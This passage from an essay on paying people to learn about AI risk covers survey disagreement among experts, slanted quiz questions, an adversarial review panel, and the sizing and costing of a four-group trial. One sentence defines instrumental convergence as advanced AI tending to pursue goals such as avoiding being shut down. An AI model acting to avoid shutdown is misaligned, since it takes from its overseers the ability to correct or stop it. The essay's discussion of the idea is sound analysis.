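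A new administration can also change an official test. The first Trump administration lengthened the US citizenship test in 2020, the Biden administration restored the 2008 version, and in 2025 the second Trump administration brought back the longer one with modifications, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *USCIS implements updated naturalization civics test* (2025). A letter published by the Office of Senator Hirono (2025) complained that the public had little warning and no proper chance to comment. The changes mostly concerned length and difficulty, so they are weak evidence of partisan content, but they do support Somin's fear, in a later post on The Volokh Conspiracy, that governments might not keep a test fair even if a politically diverse team wrote a fair one.

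### Why AI risk is harder to mark

A civics test can include questions with agreed answers, such as how many senators each state has, but much of what people want to know about AI risk has no agreed answer. A sponsor can also mislead people using only accurate figures.

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes that answers ranged from 0% to 100%. A sponsor could teach the mean to alarm people or the median to reassure them.

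A sponsor who wanted to reassure people could use a different survey. In 2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to name their biggest worry (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3% named existential risk, while 5.4% named the public's misunderstanding of AI. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because a researcher can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about criminals using AI.

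The researchers also disagree about how surveys should ask about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main association of AI researchers, declined to take part in the 2023 survey because he thought many questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, replies in its *FAQ* that four differently worded questions gave similar results, with medians of 5% or 10%. That reasonably answers the complaint about wording, but it can't show how researchers who declined, as Dietterich did, would have answered.

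The definition of a catastrophe matters even more. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. In this survey, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey that used a much narrower definition, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance of AI causing this by 2030 at 1% if AI progress is rapid and 0.08% if it is slow. For 2100, the figures were 10% and 2%. "What chance do experts give an AI catastrophe?" is therefore a bad quiz question, even though each figure is accurate.

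Individual experts are unsure too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. In the same panel's survey published in June 2026, the median expert expected AI able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job by 2050, and the middle half of the range ran from 2039 to 2065. These dates assume it happens this century, which the median expert thought 80% likely, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If the two medians can be combined, the chance by 2050 is only about 40%, which a learner who memorised "experts expect it by 2050" would not know.

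Facts can change while people are still studying them. When that survey opened on April 20, the best AI models could complete software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, succeeding 80% of the time on a benchmark run by the research group METR. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported a model that managed tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes. A quiz written in April and marked in May would have penalised the learners who followed the news most closely. Every such question needs a date in it, and somebody has to recheck the answers just before each test.

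Governments, AI companies and campaigners all have reasons to prefer some test questions over others. A government that wants AI investment may avoid awkward topics, and Malta's government won't publish its agreement with OpenAI. A company may prefer lessons on using chatbots carefully to lessons on whether it should build stronger ones. Krantz's proposal would reward an understanding of the risks roughly like Yudkowsky's, so the test would favor one side's view.

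AI is not a neutral judge of the right answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 models from 33 developers the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than among people. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their agreement may only reflect that text's assumptions.

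### Which questions could earn money

A sponsor can avoid some of these problems by paying for different things depending on the question. The examples below distinguish between settled facts, reports of what people think, and open judgments.

| Type of question | Example | What earns the money |
|---|---|---|
| Settled fact | Between 2022 and 2025, did the cybercrime losses reported to the FBI fall, stay level or roughly double? | The right answer: they roughly doubled, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion |
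| Settled fact | Does a confident tone mean that a chatbot's answer is correct? | The right answer: no |
| Report of views | In the mid-2026 expert survey, did rapid AI progress make a catastrophe more or less likely? Give one reason why some forecasters put the risk lower than others | The right answer (more likely), and a reason those forecasters would recognise, such as that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first |
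| Open judgment | Should governments halt the most advanced AI research? | A finished answer that gives a serious reason on each side, whatever it concludes |
| Open judgment | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Nothing for any particular number |

Cybercrime losses doubled, but that doesn't show that AI caused the increase, so a question that assumed it did would be slanted.

Technical terms can also bias a quiz. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), only 21% of the AI experts surveyed had heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being shut down. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such terms. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who find a risk implausible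 don't bother to read about it. A course can teach the term, but a quiz full of such terms would mainly reward people who have already read a lot by writers worried about AI.

Even a test with a fully correct answer key can be unfair if fifteen of its twenty questions are about disasters, so the sponsor has to check the mix of topics as well as each question.

### Asking opponents to approve the test

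In an adversarial review, people who disagree about AI risk would have to approve the questions together. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* shows that this kind of cooperation is possible. Three forecasters who expect AI to transform the world within a decade or so and two researchers who expect much slower change learned some of each other's views at a workshop and in conversation. Nicholas Carlini wrote a first draft of their common ground, and everyone edited it until it represented their views. They agreed on eleven statements, including that nobody has solved the problem of training AI to behave as people intend.

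But agreement between opponents doesn't make a statement true. For example, both camps agreed that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, which many workers would dispute. A test could include questions about what the two camps agreed on, but payment shouldn't depend on whether people agree with them.

A workable panel might have three people who are very worried about advanced AI, three who think those fears are exaggerated, and two specialists in harms such as fraud and discrimination. Each camp could propose a share of the questions, and a question would need support from every camp before it could carry a cash reward. A single reviewer shouldn't be able to veto a question, or the test might end up with nothing but definitions. Whoever chooses the panel should pick worried members whom other worried experts respect, and sceptics whom other sceptical experts respect.

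The panel could then try the questions on well-informed people from each camp. If 80% of the worried group and 50% of the sceptics answer a question correctly, although the two groups do equally well on the rest of the test, the panel should check the wording for bias.

Telling the public about the panel might also help, though it could have side effects. In a study of 14,000 American voters, Cao and Athey (2024) told some of them that both parties oversee elections. This raised trust by 5 percentage points but lowered turnout by 1.4 points, perhaps because moderate voters felt less needed.

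### A trial with four groups

Once a sponsor has a fair test, it can find out whether payment helps. Suppose it runs a course of five weekly classes and randomly assigns each person who signs up to one of four offers.

| Group | Offer |
|---|---|
| Free course | No payment for learning |
| Attendance | $20 for each of the five classes |
| Test | $5 for each correct answer on a supervised test of 20 questions after the last class |
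| Split | $50 for completing the course, then $2.50 for each correct answer on a supervised retest of 20 questions six months later |

Each paid offer is worth up to $100, so the offers differ mainly in what the sponsor pays for. None has a pass mark, because the school trials suggest that one could discourage weaker learners. Everybody gets the same classes and text reminders, and takes a short test before the draw.

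All four groups should take both the test after the last class and the retest. Otherwise the split group might remember more because of the extra test rather than the money. The sponsor could pay everyone a flat $20 to come to the retest.

The main result would come from a supervised test with new questions, given a year after the course and six months after the last payment to anyone. Participants should know that researchers may contact them again but not when, because they could prepare if they knew the date. The sponsor would pay them $20 for turning up and offer everyone the same surprise reward for correct answers, to even out their effort.

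Some questions should cover events since the course, and a few should ask people to argue both sides of an open question. Markers shouldn't know which group wrote an answer. If the test group leads after the last class but not a year later, the prize probably led people to cram. If the split group leads after a year, a delayed payment is worth considering. If the attendance group comes to more classes but learns no more than the free group, paying people to attend has not improved their understanding.

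The draw happens after people sign up, so the trial can't show whether money would attract people who would otherwise stay away. A sponsor could test this cheaply by mailing different offers to randomly chosen addresses. About 430 letters per offer would be enough to detect a rise in sign-ups from 5% to 10%. Recruiting at talks about AI would give misleading results. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of human power at about 50%, ten times the researchers' median.

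### How many people it needs

Small payments probably have small effects on what people know a year later, so the trial has to be large. The usual formula for comparing two groups is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% if payment makes no difference. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. With d at 0.1, the answer is about 1,570 people per group. If 30% drop out before the final test, the sponsor has to recruit about 2,240 per group, or nearly 9,000 in all.

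The table shows how these numbers change if one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Needed per group at the final test | To recruit per group if 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD, as above | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| Effect of 0.2 SD | 390 | 560 |
| Effect of 0.05 SD | 6,280 | 8,970 |
| 90% chance of detection instead of 80% | 2,100 | 3,000 |
| First test predicts final scores fairly well (correlation of 0.5) | 1,180 | 1,680 |
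| Stricter standard for comparing every pair of groups | 2,420 | 3,460 |
| Separate classes of 20 for each offer | 3,060 | 4,370 |

Four groups make six possible pairs. If payment had no effect, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about a fifth of the time, so the sponsor would need the stricter standard. It could avoid much of this cost by choosing one or two main comparisons in advance.

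The last row matters if people would resent classmates who got a better offer. Giving everyone in a class the same offer avoids this, but one good teacher can then raise 20 scores at once, so each extra learner adds less information. I assumed a correlation of 0.05 between classmates' scores.

 A higher figure would require still more people.

Even with 1,570 people per group, a trial could detect only large effects on the learners who start with the least knowledge. The lowest fifth would include 314 people per group, enough to detect a difference of about 0.22 standard deviations, which is as large as the loss in maths among the weakest pupils in Houston. A sponsor worried about smaller losses should recruit extra beginners.

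With 2,240 recruits per group, the three paid offers would cost at most $672,000. If 70% of recruits came to each later test, the flat fees would add about $251,000, a surprise reward of up to $20 would add another $125,000, and supervision at $3 a sitting would add about $65,000. The total is about $1.1 million, not counting teaching, rooms, staff and question writing. Cao and Athey's experiment had a grant of $100,000, or about $7 a voter, but it didn't include teaching a course.

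### What each additional learner costs

Suppose a sponsor later pays 10,000 people $100 each, or $1 million in total. After a year, 38% of them understand the subject, by a standard set in advance, compared with 30% of similar people who took the free course. The payments gave 800 more people a lasting understanding, at a cost of $1,250 each. The other 3,000 who understand would have learned without the money, so dividing the $1 million by all 3,800 would understate the cost, at $263 each.

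The calculation is simple to repeat with other assumptions:

cost per additional learner = average payment per person ÷ increase in the share who understand

| Average payment | Increase | Cost per additional durable learner |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 12 points | $833 |
| $100 | 8 points | $1,250 |
| $100 | 4 points | $2,500 |
| $100 | 2 points | $5,000 |
| $40 | 4 points | $1,000 |

The 8-point increase is fairly optimistic. If scores follow a bell curve, payment would have to raise them by about 0.22 standard deviations (SD) to achieve it. An effect of 0.1 SD would raise the share who understand from 30% to only about 33.6%, at a cost of roughly $2,800 per additional learner. Even if a trial with 1,570 people per group found an 8-point increase, the result could be off by chance. The true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 4.7 to 11.3 points, which would put the cost per additional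 learner between about $2,130 and $890.

The sponsor should also compare payment with other uses of the money. If the free course costs $50 a person to teach, and only 10% of people would understand the subject without it, the course raises that share by 20 points, at $250 per durable learner. Spending the $1 million on 20,000 more free places would then produce 4,000 durable learners instead of 800, provided that enough people came and learned as much as the first group. Later recruits would probably be less keen, but the extra places would still be the better use of the money unless the gain among them fell below 4 points. Payment makes more sense once everyone willing to take the free course has taken it.
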